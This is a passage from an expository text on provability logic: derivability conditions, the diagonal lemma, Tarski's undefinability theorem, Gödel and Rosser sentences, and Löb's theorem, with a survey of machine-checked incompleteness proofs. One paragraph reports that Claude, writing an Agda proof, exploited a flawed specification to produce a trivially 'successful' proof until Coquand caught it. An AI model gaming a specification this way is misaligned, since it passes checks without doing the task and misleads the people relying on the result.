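The unformalised fact, called Σ1-completeness, has a short proof by induction on the structure of the sentence. Q can evaluate any term without variables using the axioms for + and ×, for example by proving SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0. It also proves that different numerals stand for different numbers, so it decides every equation between such terms. "And" and "or" add no difficulty. A statement about every number up to 5 reduces to six cases, because Q proves that any such number is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A "there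 is" statement follows from one provable instance.

The formalised version makes the same claim within T. For every Σ1 formula φ(x), T proves

∀x (φ(x) → Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝))

The dot again means that the numeral of x goes into the quoted formula. The variable is necessary because the induction must handle formulas such as φ(v) before ∃v φ(v).

The argument repeatedly uses the following transfer rule. If T proves ∀x (φ(x) → ψ(x)), then T proves ∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → Prov_T(⌜ψ(ẋ)⌝)). The rule follows from versions of D1 and D2 with dotted variables, which T proves in much the same way as the plain ones. The cases for equations below follow Kurahashi.

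- **z = x.** T proves x = x for every x, so it proves ∀x Prov_T(⌜ẋ = ẋ⌝). If z and x are equal, they have the same numeral, and Prov_T(⌜ż = ẋ⌝) follows.
- **z = 0 and z = Sx.** These reduce to the previous case, because 0 is its own numeral and the numeral of Sx is S followed by the numeral of x.
- **z = x + y.** T uses induction on y. If y is 0, then z = x, so Prov_T(⌜ż = ẋ⌝), and the transfer rule turns this into Prov_T(⌜ż = ẋ + 0⌝). For the step, suppose the claim holds for y and every x. If z = x + Sy, then also z = Sx + y, so the hypothesis gives Prov_T(⌜ż = Sẋ + ẏ⌝). T proves Sx + y = x + Sy, and the transfer rule does the rest.
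- **z = x × y.** The induction is similar, but it runs on the longer equation z = x × y + w. Each step moves one x out of the product and into the sum, since x × Sy + w = x × y + (x + w).
- **Longer equations, and ≠.** One can break up a long term by naming the intermediate values: z = S(x × y) means that for some w, z = Sw and w = x × y. Two terms s and t differ when s + Sv = t or t + Sv = s for some v.
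- **"And" and "or".** T proves φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)), so two uses of D2 combine a proof of φ with a proof of ψ. For "or", the transfer rule is enough.
- **"For every v below y".** T uses induction on y again. There is nothing below 0. A number below Sy is either below y or equal to y, so T combines a proof for the numbers below y with a proof for y itself.
- **"There is a v".** If φ(v) holds, then Prov_T(⌜φ(v̇)⌝), and since φ(v) implies ∃v φ(v), the transfer rule gives Prov_T(⌜∃v φ(v)⌝).

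Kurahashi avoids the case of the bounded quantifier "for every v below y" by using the theorem of Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich. PA proves this theorem, so every Σ1 formula is equivalent in PA to one stating that a polynomial equation has a solution.

D3 is a special case of provable Σ1-completeness. For every φ, Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is a Σ1 sentence, so T proves that if it is true, it is provable in T.

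The induction fails at the unbounded quantifier "for every v". If φ(v) holds for every v, the induction hypothesis gives a proof of each instance, but no single proof of the generalisation. Rineke Verbrugge's *Provability Logic*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "v does not code a proof of a contradiction". For a consistent T, each instance is a true statement that T proves by calculation. The generalisation is Con(T), which T does not prove.

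### How weak the theory can be

PA has all the induction these arguments require. EA allows induction only for bounded formulas, and "there is a proof of ż = ẋ + ẏ" is not bounded. However, we can express an upper bound on the proof's code with a fixed number of exponentials, so EA can instead use induction on "there is a proof with code below this bound".

EA can also prove the derivability conditions for a stronger theory such as PA. Joining two proofs is the same operation on strings in PA as in EA, whatever the axioms mean. If PA proves φ, then EA proves Prov_PA(⌜φ⌝), and EA also proves the implications in D2 and D3 for Prov_PA.

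Below EA, without the axiom for exponentiation, a theory may be unable to prove that every x has a numeral, because the code of the numeral of x is larger than 2^x. Binary numerals solve this problem, but a proof by cases can still be too long. The sentence "every v below 2^k passes the test" takes about k symbols in binary, whereas a proof that goes through the cases has at least 2^k lines. A theory that cannot prove that such long proofs exist cannot use the argument above.

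D3 can hold in some of these theories because it needs less than the full result. Prf_T describes a test that is fast compared with the length of the proof, and a theory can prove that fast calculations have short proofs. According to Verbrugge, the principles of provability logic, which include all three conditions, hold for IΔ0 + Ω1. This theory has induction for bounded formulas and an axiom that x^(log x) always exists. If x has k binary digits, x^(log x) has about k², while 2^x has about 2^k.

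Saitou and Noguchi note that formalised Σ1-completeness is an open problem for S¹₂, a weak theory designed for reasoning about fast computations, so a proof of D3 there has to use a sharper result about a smaller class of formulas. Dos Santos (2023) reports in *On Notions of Provability* that D3 itself is open for IΔ0 without Ω1. To study the condition, dos Santos built another weak theory, matched to computations with limited memory.

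### From Gödel's sketch to Löb's conditions

Gödel's 1931 paper proved the first incompleteness theorem in detail but only sketched the proof of the second. The idea was to carry out the proof of the first theorem inside the theory itself. Gödel labelled the paper "Part I" and promised the details in a sequel, which never appeared.

Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939, in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. In Kurahashi's formulation, they required the following of the provability predicate:

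1. If T proves φ → ψ, then T proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → Prov_T(⌜ψ⌝).
2. T proves that if a formula with a free variable x is provable, then so is the result of putting the numeral of any number for x. (They stated this for negated formulas.)
3. For every primitive recursive function f, T proves f(x) = 0 → Prov_T(⌜f(ẋ) = 0⌝). A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start.

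Condition 3 is formalised completeness for calculations, and it does the work that D3 does in later proofs.

Martin Löb published the present conditions in 1955, while answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. Hilbert and Bernays had already established D1 and D2, and Löb added D3. The new conditions involve only provability and "if … then", without functions or free variables. Logicians could therefore study provability with the methods of modal logic, the logic of operators such as "necessarily".

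Stating the derivability conditions without variables saves little work in verifying them, because the usual proof of D3 uses variables anyway. Wilfried Buchholz showed in lecture notes that the versions of D1 and D2 with variables imply formalised Σ1-completeness. If the predicate is itself Σ1, D3 also follows. Kurahashi weakened the assumptions further, to plain D1 and the transfer rule. Every predicate built in the standard way satisfies these two assumptions, by a theorem that *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) attributes to Solomon Feferman.

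### Machine-checked proofs

Proof checkers do not accept "and similarly inside T", so using one shows which steps take work. Russell O'Connor's *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* gives a complete proof of the first incompleteness theorem in the proof checker Coq and explains why the second does not follow. If O'Connor had written a formal proof in PA, a machine could have converted it into a PA proof that PA proves the first theorem, and the second would have followed from that. But the proof was in Coq's logic, so the reasoning inside PA still had to be done. O'Connor expected D3, the condition that follows from formalised Σ1-completeness, to be the hardest part.

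Lawrence Paulson fully proved the second theorem in Isabelle, as described in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021). His theory is about hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. Sets can represent lists directly, so he did not need the β function or the Chinese remainder theorem.

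D3 was still the obstacle. To prove the first theorem, Paulson needed an equation about the codes of certain formulas. The companion paper, *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2021), explains that he did not have to derive this equation formally within set theory, because it is a true sentence of the simple kind corresponding to Σ1, and ordinary completeness guarantees that such sentences have derivations. The same argument does not work for D3, which requires deriving completeness itself.

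D2, modus ponens for the provability predicate, was easier to prove. In *Löb's Theorem*, Bailitis (2024) added a proof of Löb's theorem to Paulson's work and reported that D2 followed readily from what Paulson had already proved.

D1 can be proved with even less work. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster presented *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* in 2025 (Rocq is the new name for Coq). In an earlier talk, Bailitis obtained a predicate satisfying D1 and its converse without building a proof checker in arithmetic. A program can list the theorems of PA, and a general principle about computation then gives a formula for the list. This formula is enough for the first incompleteness theorem. But the construction doesn't show how the formula behaves when proofs are combined, so D2 and D3 still have to be proved.

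Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proof, completed in September 2024, works in the arithmetic theory IΣ1. They reason about sets by treating each number as the set of positions where its binary expansion has a 1. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, with 1s at positions 0, 2 and 3 counting from the right, so it stands for the set {0, 2, 3}. They first had to show that even a theory with only bounded induction can define exponentiation and prove its basic properties. After defining terms, formulas and proofs inside IΣ1 and proving the accompanying induction principles, they could verify the three conditions routinely.

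Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, reported a proof written in the proof checker Agda. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote all of its roughly 50,000 lines, following lecture notes from 1963. The theory has no quantifiers, and the proof codes lists as nested pairs. Instead of a provability predicate, it uses a function, thmT, whose values thmT(0), thmT(1), ... are the codes of the theorems.

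The main lemma corresponds to the first cases of the induction for D3. It formalises, inside the theory, the fact that the theory can calculate f(n) for any of its functions f and any number n. The lemma depends on the numeral of x containing no variables, a detail that the lecture notes omit. This is obvious for 0, S0 and SS0, but the theory has to prove it for every x by induction. Coquand had to tell Claude to do this.

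An earlier version failed because the specification of thmT required the function to list every theorem, but not to list only theorems. A function that meets this requirement might also list 0 = 1. The theory would then refute the supposed consistency statement by a single calculation, and the second incompleteness theorem would be trivial. Claude gave a trivial proof of this kind, and Coquand noticed that the formula no longer expressed provability. In the final version, thmT returns the code of 0 = 0 for any input that does not code a proof.

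## Keeping provability apart from truth

Truth obeys rules much like D2: if φ → ψ and φ are both true, then so is ψ. For a sound theory, whose theorems are all true, one might hope that Prov_T and truth hold of exactly the same sentences. They never do, and the proof rests on a short construction, the diagonal lemma:

For every formula A(x) whose only free variable is x, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

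The diagonal lemma holds for every theory T that contains Q. Applying it to "x is not true" shows that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, and applying it to "x is not provable in T" gives Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

### Building a sentence about its own code

The trick also works in English, and Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, introduces it that way. Let the diagonalisation of a phrase containing "x" be the result of replacing the x with the whole phrase in quotation marks. The diagonalisation of "x is short" is then: "x is short" is short. Now diagonalise the phrase "the diagonalisation of x is long". The result is

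the diagonalisation of "the diagonalisation of x is long" is long.

The sentence refers to the diagonalisation of the quoted phrase, and that diagonalisation is the sentence itself. The sentence therefore refers to itself without using the words "this sentence" or quoting itself in full.

In arithmetic, numerals take the place of quotations. The diagonalisation of a formula φ(x) is φ(⌜φ⌝), the result of putting the numeral of the formula's own code for x. The formula x₀ = x₀, for example, has the code 2,700,000,000,000, so its diagonalisation is the sentence stating that 2,700,000,000,000 equals itself. Diagonalising is a calculation, so there is a formula Diag(x, y) that represents it in Q. If n codes the diagonalisation of the formula coded by m, then Q proves ∀y (Diag(m, y) ↔ y = n), with numerals for m and n. Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, then needs only a few lines to prove the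 lemma:

1. Let B(x) be ∀y (Diag(x, y) → A(y)). This expresses that the diagonalisation of the formula coded by x has the property A.
2. Let D be the diagonalisation of B, which is ∀y (Diag(⌜B⌝, y) → A(y)).
3. Because D is the diagonalisation of B, Q proves ∀y (Diag(⌜B⌝, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝).
4. Q therefore proves D ↔ ∀y (y = ⌜D⌝ → A(y)), and the right-hand side is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝).

D contains the numeral of B's code, together with a formula for calculating D's own code from it. *The Diagonalization Lemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the usual codings make it impossible for D to contain the numeral of its own code, since the numeral would be longer than the sentence. According to Heck, a graduate student of the logician George Boolos once wrote the formula out in basic symbols, and it took about six pages.

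Most sentences of this kind are harmless. With prime-power coding, every string has an even code, because the code starts with a power of 2. If D is the sentence that the lemma supplies for "x is even", T proves that ⌜D⌝ is even, so T proves D. T refutes the corresponding sentence for "x is odd" in the same way.

People often describe the lemma by saying that D "says of itself" that it has the property A. Raatikainen warns in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that this suggests too much. T proves that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, but this doesn't settle whether they have the same meaning. In 1931 Gödel proved only the case he needed, and Carnap stated the lemma in general form in 1934.

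### No formula defines arithmetical truth

Suppose someone proposes a formula Tr(x) as a definition of arithmetical truth. It should be true of the code of φ when φ is true, and false of it when φ is false. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬Tr(x). This gives a sentence λ for which Q proves

λ ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝)

Everything Q proves is true, so this equivalence is true. Tr(⌜λ⌝) is therefore false if λ is true and true if λ is false, so Tr misclassifies λ. Tarski's theorem is that every such formula misclassifies some sentence. The lemma always produces one, even if the formula correctly classifies every other sentence checked.

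The argument resembles the liar paradox, in which someone says "what I am now saying is false". The paradox produces a contradiction in English because we assume that the word "true" works for every English sentence, whereas the arithmetical argument shows only that the proposed formula Tr does not define truth. Forbidding sentences to refer directly to themselves would not avoid this result. Heck extends the lemma to pairs of sentences and obtains a λ equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜μ⌝) and a μ equivalent to Tr(⌜λ⌝), so Tr must be wrong about at least one of them.

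A version of the theorem concerns what theories prove. If T is consistent and contains Q, then there is no formula Tr(x) in the language of T for which T proves Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of that language. Otherwise T would prove both λ ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝) and λ ↔ Tr(⌜λ⌝), which contradict each other. The axioms of T need not be computably enumerable, so the result holds even for the theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic.

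Tarski concluded that a definition of truth for a language belongs in a richer language. One can add a new symbol for arithmetical truth, with axioms to govern it, but the enlarged language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

### Gödel's sentence

Prov_T is one formula that somebody might propose as a definition of truth. The diagonal lemma applied to ¬Prov_T(x) produces the sentence on which it fails. This is Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves

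G ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝)

If T is sound, it proves neither G nor ¬G. A false G would be provable, and a sound theory proves no false sentence, so G is true and T does not prove it. T does not prove ¬G either, because ¬G is false. Gödel's published proof does not use the notion of truth and assumes less than soundness.

Suppose T proves G. By D1, T also proves Prov_T(⌜G⌝). But T proves that G is equivalent to ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝), so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. The consistency assumption is necessary because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including G.

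Consistency alone does not prevent T from refuting G, so Gödel assumed a stronger property, ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no formula φ(x) for which it proves ∃x φ(x) and also refutes each of φ(0), φ(S0), φ(SS0) and so on. Suppose a consistent T proves ¬G. Then T proves that some number codes a proof of G. But T is consistent, so it does not prove G, and no number codes such a proof. T therefore refutes, for each number, the claim that it codes a proof of G, so T is not ω-consistent.

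The logician Georg Kreisel later observed that Σ1-soundness suffices. If T is Σ1-sound, it is consistent, so G has no proof, and Prov_T(⌜G⌝) is a false Σ1 sentence that T does not prove. Smith weakens the assumption once more, to the consistency of T + Con(T), and shows that it cannot be weakened further. In other words, T must not prove ¬Con(T). For theories that satisfy D1 and D2, it takes only a few steps to see why this is the exact condition:

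- Suppose T proves ¬G. Then T proves Prov_T(⌜G⌝), by the equivalence for G. By D1, T also proves Prov_T(⌜¬G⌝). By D2, T can combine the two into Prov_T(⌜0=1⌝), which is ¬Con(T).
- Suppose T proves ¬Con(T), meaning that it proves Prov_T(⌜0=1⌝). Everything follows from 0 = 1, so by D1 and D2, T proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) for every sentence φ. In particular it proves Prov_T(⌜G⌝), and therefore ¬G.

The first incompleteness theorem for Gödel's sentence G therefore needs a stronger assumption for one half than for the other. T does not prove G if T is consistent, but to conclude that T does not refute G, we must also assume that T does not prove its own inconsistency.

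In 1936 Rosser replaced Gödel's sentence with a sentence R that T can neither prove nor refute if T is consistent. R is equivalent in T to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code". Suppose T is consistent and some number p codes a proof of ¬R. Then no number up to p codes a proof of R, and T proves this by calculation. So T proves that every proof of R has a code larger than p, which is the code of a proof of ¬R. This implies R, so T would prove R as well and be inconsistent. A similar calculation shows that T does not prove R.

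Adding G to T as an axiom does not complete the theory, because T + G has its own Gödel sentence. So does every theory that contains Q and has axioms a machine can list. Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, used the proof checker Isabelle to work out sufficient conditions for the incompleteness theorems while leaving the logic only partly specified.

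### Definable, but not the same as truth

Tarski's theorem also completes the shorter argument that first led Gödel to incompleteness, which doesn't use the sentence G. Prov_T defines the theorems of T, but no formula defines the truths, so if T is sound, it can't prove every truth. Stronger axioms don't change this, because the theorems of the stronger theory also have a Σ1 definition.

Undefinability is a stronger property than uncomputability. No algorithm decides which sentences are theorems of PA, although a machine can list them. No machine can even list the sentences that PA does not prove, yet the formula ¬Prov_PA(x) defines them. Arithmetical truth is not defined by any arithmetical formula, however many quantifiers the formula has.

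### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

The condition that T does not prove ¬Con(T) may look idle, since it is natural to expect a consistent theory to meet it. But let U be the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), the earlier example of a theory that is consistent but not Σ1-sound. U proves that U is inconsistent:

1. U proves Prov_PA(⌜0=1⌝), because this is its extra axiom.
2. The axiom formula for U is Ax_PA(x) ∨ x = ⌜¬Con(PA)⌝. Anything that passes the test for a proof in PA therefore also passes the test for a proof in U, and U can prove this.
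3. So U proves Prov_U(⌜0=1⌝), the negation of Con(U).

U proves the sentence Prov_U(⌜0 = 1⌝), which is false because U does not prove 0 = 1. The error comes from U's false axiom. The formula Prov_U is correct, since among the ordinary numbers it is true of exactly the codes of theorems of U.

The case is easier to picture with a program that runs through the numbers and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The program never halts, but U proves that it does. For each n, U also proves that the program has not halted after n steps. U is still consistent, because no finite collection of these statements rules out halting later. However, U is not ω-consistent, and it refutes its Gödel sentence because it proves its own inconsistency.

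In any model of U, some element e satisfies Prf_PA(e, ⌜0=1⌝). *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) points out that e must be nonstandard.

In the model, e codes a list whose last line is the ordinary formula 0 = S0. Each line is an axiom or follows from one or two earlier lines by a rule of logic, so we can trace paths back from the last line through the lines it depends on. If every path reached an axiom after finitely many steps, and every line along the way were an ordinary formula, the lines on these paths would make up an actual proof of 0 = S0 in PA. There is no such proof, so either some path never ends or some line is nonstandard, a "formula" with more symbols than any ordinary number.

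U also shows why it is risky to argue that a Gödel sentence is true because it "says" that it has no proof. Smith finds this argument in well-known textbooks, which introduce G as *any* sentence that T proves equivalent to ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝). In U, the false sentence 0 = 1 fits that description, because U refutes both 0 = 1 and ¬Prov_U(⌜0=1⌝) and so proves them equivalent. The argument does work for the G that the diagonal lemma builds from the standard Prov_T. Q alone proves the equivalence for this G, so the equivalence is true even when T is unsound, and G is therefore true whenever T is consistent.

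U proves its own inconsistency, but a theory can be wrong about what it proves without doing so. Smith considers the theory V, which adds to PA the axiom "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent". This axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, so V is not Σ1-sound, but V does not prove its own inconsistency and so does not refute its Gödel sentence. The axiom amounts to the claim that PA proves ¬Con(PA). Since V contains PA, V proves that V proves ¬Con(PA). But V does not prove ¬Con(PA), because it would then also prove its own inconsistency.

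### How truth, proof and provable provability diverge

The claims "φ is true", "T proves φ" and "T proves that T proves φ" are easy to confuse. The table shows which combinations can occur, assuming that PA is sound. G is the Gödel sentence of PA.

| Sentence φ | Theory T | Is φ true? | Does T prove φ? | Does T prove Prov_T(⌜φ⌝)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | PA | yes | yes | yes |
| G | PA | yes | no | no |
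| 0 = 1 | PA | no | no | no |
| Con(PA) | U | yes | no | yes |
| ¬Con(PA) | U | no | yes | yes |
| 0 = 1 | U | no | no | yes |

By D1, any theory T in this subject that proves φ also proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), so two combinations are missing from the table. For a Σ1-sound theory, the last two columns always agree. A sound theory can therefore produce only the patterns in the three rows for PA. In one of those rows, φ is true but not provable in the theory.

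A proof of Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is evidence for φ only to someone who already trusts T to some degree. A proof of Prov_U(⌜φ⌝) in U is no evidence for φ, because U proves Prov_U(⌜φ⌝) for every φ.

### Truth predicates for sentences of limited complexity

Tarski's theorem rules out one formula that works for every sentence. It doesn't rule out a formula that works for every sentence up to a fixed complexity, and such formulas are not hard to build. Gruza and Łełyk (2023), in *Varieties of truth definitions*, measure complexity by depth, the number of logical signs nested inside one another, and take ¬, ∧ and ∃ as the basic signs. An equation has depth 0. The formula Tr₀(x) states that x codes an equation between two terms without variables and that the terms have the same value. For n greater than 0, Tr_n(x) states that x codes a sentence for which one of the following holds:

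- The sentence has depth less than n, and Tr_{n−1}(x).
- It has depth n and the form ¬φ, and Tr_{n−1} does not hold of φ.
- It has depth n and the form φ ∧ ψ, and Tr_{n−1} holds of both φ and ψ.
- It has depth n and the form ∃v φ(v), and for some z, Tr_{n−1}(⌜φ(ż)⌝).

For example, the sentence ¬∃v (Sv = 0) has depth 2. Tr₂ holds of it exactly when Tr₁ does not hold of ∃v (Sv = 0), that is, when there is no z for which Tr₀ holds of the equation Sż = 0. The two sides of that equation have the values z + 1 and 0, so Tr₂ holds of the sentence exactly when there is no z with Sz = 0, which is what the sentence means. The same argument works for any sentence φ of depth n or less, and it gives a proof in PA of Tr_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

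Each formula contains the previous one five times, so Tr₃ contains 125 copies of Tr₀. A single definition modelled on the one for "x codes a formula" would avoid this growth, but it would work only for bounded sentences. The definition of "x codes a formula" used a finite list showing how to build the formula step by step. The corresponding list for truth would record the truth values of all the simpler sentences on which the truth of x depends. For a bounded sentence this list is finite, so a number can code it. But the truth of ∀v φ(v) depends on φ(0), φ(S0), φ(SS0) and so on without end, and no number codes an infinite list.

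The finite lists are still useful because they give one truth predicate for all bounded sentences, whatever their depth. This predicate can be extended to Σ1 sentences by adding a quantifier. The sentence ∃v φ(v), with φ bounded, is true if φ(ż) is true for some z. A Σ2 sentence is true if, for some z, the negation of the remaining Π1 sentence is not true. That negation is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, so the Σ1 predicate applies to it. Repeating this step gives a truth predicate for the Σn sentences at each fixed n. According to *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020), the predicate for Σn sentences can itself be a Σn formula, and the one for Πn sentences a Πn formula. PA proves that these predicates have the properties expected of truth. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) includes modus ponens among these properties.

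The truth predicate for Σn sentences cannot be equivalent to a Πn formula. If it were, "x is not a true Σn sentence" would be equivalent to a Σn formula. The diagonal construction would then give a liar sentence λ that is Σn, and the predicate would have to hold of λ exactly when λ is true, which is impossible. So the predicates need more quantifiers as n increases.

The formulas Tr_n cannot be joined into one by defining "x is true" as "there is an n such that Tr_n(x)". That definition is not a formula of arithmetic, because the n in Tr_n is a label for telling infinitely many formulas apart, and a quantifier cannot range over it. Writing out "Tr₀(x) or Tr₁(x) or Tr₂(x) …" would take an infinitely long formula. Although a program can print Tr_n when given n, printing a formula is different from stating that it holds.

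The liar sentence does not lead to a contradiction for any single Tr_n. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ_n equivalent to ¬Tr_n(⌜λ_n⌝). Tr_n holds only of sentences of depth n or less, and λ_n has depth greater than n because it contains the formula Tr_n. So Tr_n does not hold of λ_n, which means λ_n is true. PA proves λ_n, and a later predicate in the sequence holds of it.

We can also use these predicates to learn more about e, the nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 1 in a model of U. For each ordinary n, PA can use a partial truth predicate to prove that IΣn, the part of PA with induction only for Σn formulas, is consistent. Every model of U satisfies PA, so for every ordinary n, e must use an induction axiom that IΣn lacks. The most complex induction axiom in e therefore concerns a "formula" with a nonstandard number of quantifier alternations, and none of the truth predicates applies to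 that formula.

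## Deriving Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem

Everything a sound theory T proves is true, so for a sound T the implication □φ → φ is true for every sentence φ. (As before, □φ is short for Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).) How many of these implications can T prove? If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, because an implication follows from its second part. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is that a theory proves no others:

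If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Anyone who trusts PA accepts, for example, that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. PA proves this implication only if it also proves the conjecture itself, even though the implication sounds much weaker.

Löb's theorem holds for every theory T that contains Q and has a provability predicate satisfying D1, D2 and D3. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1.

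### The proof, line by line

The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov_T(x) → φ, gives a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if L is provable, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines, which come from Schwarz's chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma
2. L → (□L → φ), from line 1
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by D1
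4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by D2
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by D2
6. □L → □□L, by D3
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6
8. □φ → φ, the assumption
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8
10. L, from lines 1 and 9
11. □L, from line 10 by D1
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11

The first seven lines do not use the assumption. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) reached line 7 from the observation that if T proves L, then T proves φ. If T proves L, it also proves □L by D1, and L and □L together give φ. Line 7 is this observation formalized in T.

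Line 7 gives only the provability of φ, and the assumption turns this into φ itself. The result is line 9, "if L is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L. By D1, T also proves □L, and so, by line 9, it proves φ.

The proof applies D1 at lines 3 and 11, both times to a sentence that T has already proved. D1 would not justify line 6, where □L is only the antecedent of an implication, so the proof needs D3 there.

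### The matching paradox

Löb's paper also includes, at the referee's suggestion, a paradox in ordinary English that follows the same steps. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" (Santa Claus is Schwarz's example). Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, so if B is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we are supposing that B is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if B is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what B states, so B is true, and Santa Claus exists.

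The argument, known as Curry's paradox, would prove any sentence. Löb noted that, unlike the liar paradox, it does not use the word "not".

In the English argument, we can always infer B from "B is true". In T, we can infer φ from □φ only if T proves □φ → φ, which the proof of Löb's theorem has to assume at line 8. Without this assumption, the argument stops at line 7 without reaching a contradiction. Suppose T is sound and φ is false. Then T does not prove φ, so by line 7 it does not prove L either. L is therefore true, because it is equivalent to an implication whose first part is false.

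Suppose some formula W(x) behaved like truth, with T proving W(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Then W would satisfy D1, D2 and D3, and T would prove W(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every sentence, as in the paradox. This is another proof of the version of Tarski's theorem about what theories prove.

Nonstandard models show how □φ → φ can be true but unprovable. If T does not prove φ, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □φ → φ, so by the completeness theorem T has a model in which □φ is true and φ is false. The "proof" of φ in this model is a nonstandard element, like the "proof" of 0 = 1 in a model of PA + ¬Con(PA). So if T does not prove a sentence, it also does not prove that the sentence is unprovable in T.

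### The second incompleteness theorem

Now let φ be 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the implication □(0=1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0=1), which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

Gödel noticed part of the connection long before Löb. In a short 1933 paper, as Halbach and Visser recount in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), he remarked that a theory containing arithmetic cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, because proving it for 0 = 1 would amount to proving the theory's own consistency. Löb's theorem identifies all the other cases that fail.

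Gödel's own route to the second theorem was to prove half of the first inside T, namely that a consistent T does not prove its Gödel sentence G. The derivability conditions make this short:

1. G → (□G → 0=1), because G is equivalent to ¬□G
2. □G → □(□G → 0=1), from line 1 by D1 and D2
3. □G → (□□G → □(0=1)), from line 2 by D2
4. □G → □□G, by D3
5. □G → □(0=1), from lines 3 and 4
6. Con(T) → ¬□G, from line 5

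If T also proved Con(T), it would prove ¬□G by line 6, and therefore G. But a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T).

The two routes use the same calculation. When φ is 0 = 1, the sentence L in Löb's proof is equivalent to ¬□L, so it is a Gödel sentence, and line 7 of that proof becomes line 5 here.

Smith also shows that a consistent T never proves that any sentence is unprovable in T. T proves that an inconsistent theory proves everything, so it proves ¬□φ → Con(T) for every φ. If T proved ¬□φ, it would therefore prove Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. For example, if PA is consistent, then 1 + 1 = 3 is unprovable in PA, but PA does not prove that it is. By D1, T does prove □φ whenever φ is a theorem of T.

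Taking G for φ, T proves ¬□G → Con(T). Together with line 6, this makes G and Con(T) equivalent in T. T therefore also proves

Con(T) ↔ ¬□Con(T)

so Con(T) is itself a sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability, though nobody needed the diagonal lemma to write it down. Smith takes this as a further warning against the idea that every such sentence "says of itself" that it is unprovable.

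Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, which states that T does not prove φ. T proves that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬φ, so T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

The only facts about Prov_T that these derivations use are D1, D2 and D3, and some formulas unrelated to proofs also satisfy these conditions. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) discusses the formula x = x, which is true of every number. If □φ means that the code of φ equals itself, T proves □φ for every φ, so the conditions hold trivially. The corresponding "consistency statement" is that the code of 0 = 1 differs from itself. If T is consistent, it does not prove this statement, but this has no bearing on whether T can prove its own consistency.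 The second theorem is about consistency only when the predicate expresses provability. Other formulas are true of exactly the theorems of T but violate one of the conditions, and T may prove the consistency statements built from them. In *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) describe the exact form of the second theorem as depending on the predicate and the conditions it satisfies.

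### Henkin's question

In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin published the question that led Löb to his theorem. It concerns a sentence that expresses its own provability. In modern terms, suppose T proves

H ↔ □H

A short argument shows whether T proves Gödel's sentence, but it doesn't work for H. H is true if T proves it and false if T doesn't, and neither case is contradictory.

T proves the equivalence H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it proves H, so T proves H.

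The first published reply had been different. In 1953 Georg Kreisel answered that it depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He accepted any formula P(x) for which T proves P(⌜φ⌝) exactly when T proves φ. Halbach and Visser explain a simple example that Henkin suggested to Kreisel. In a language with symbols for enough functions, there is a term t whose value is the code of the sentence

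t ≠ t ∧ Prov_T(t)

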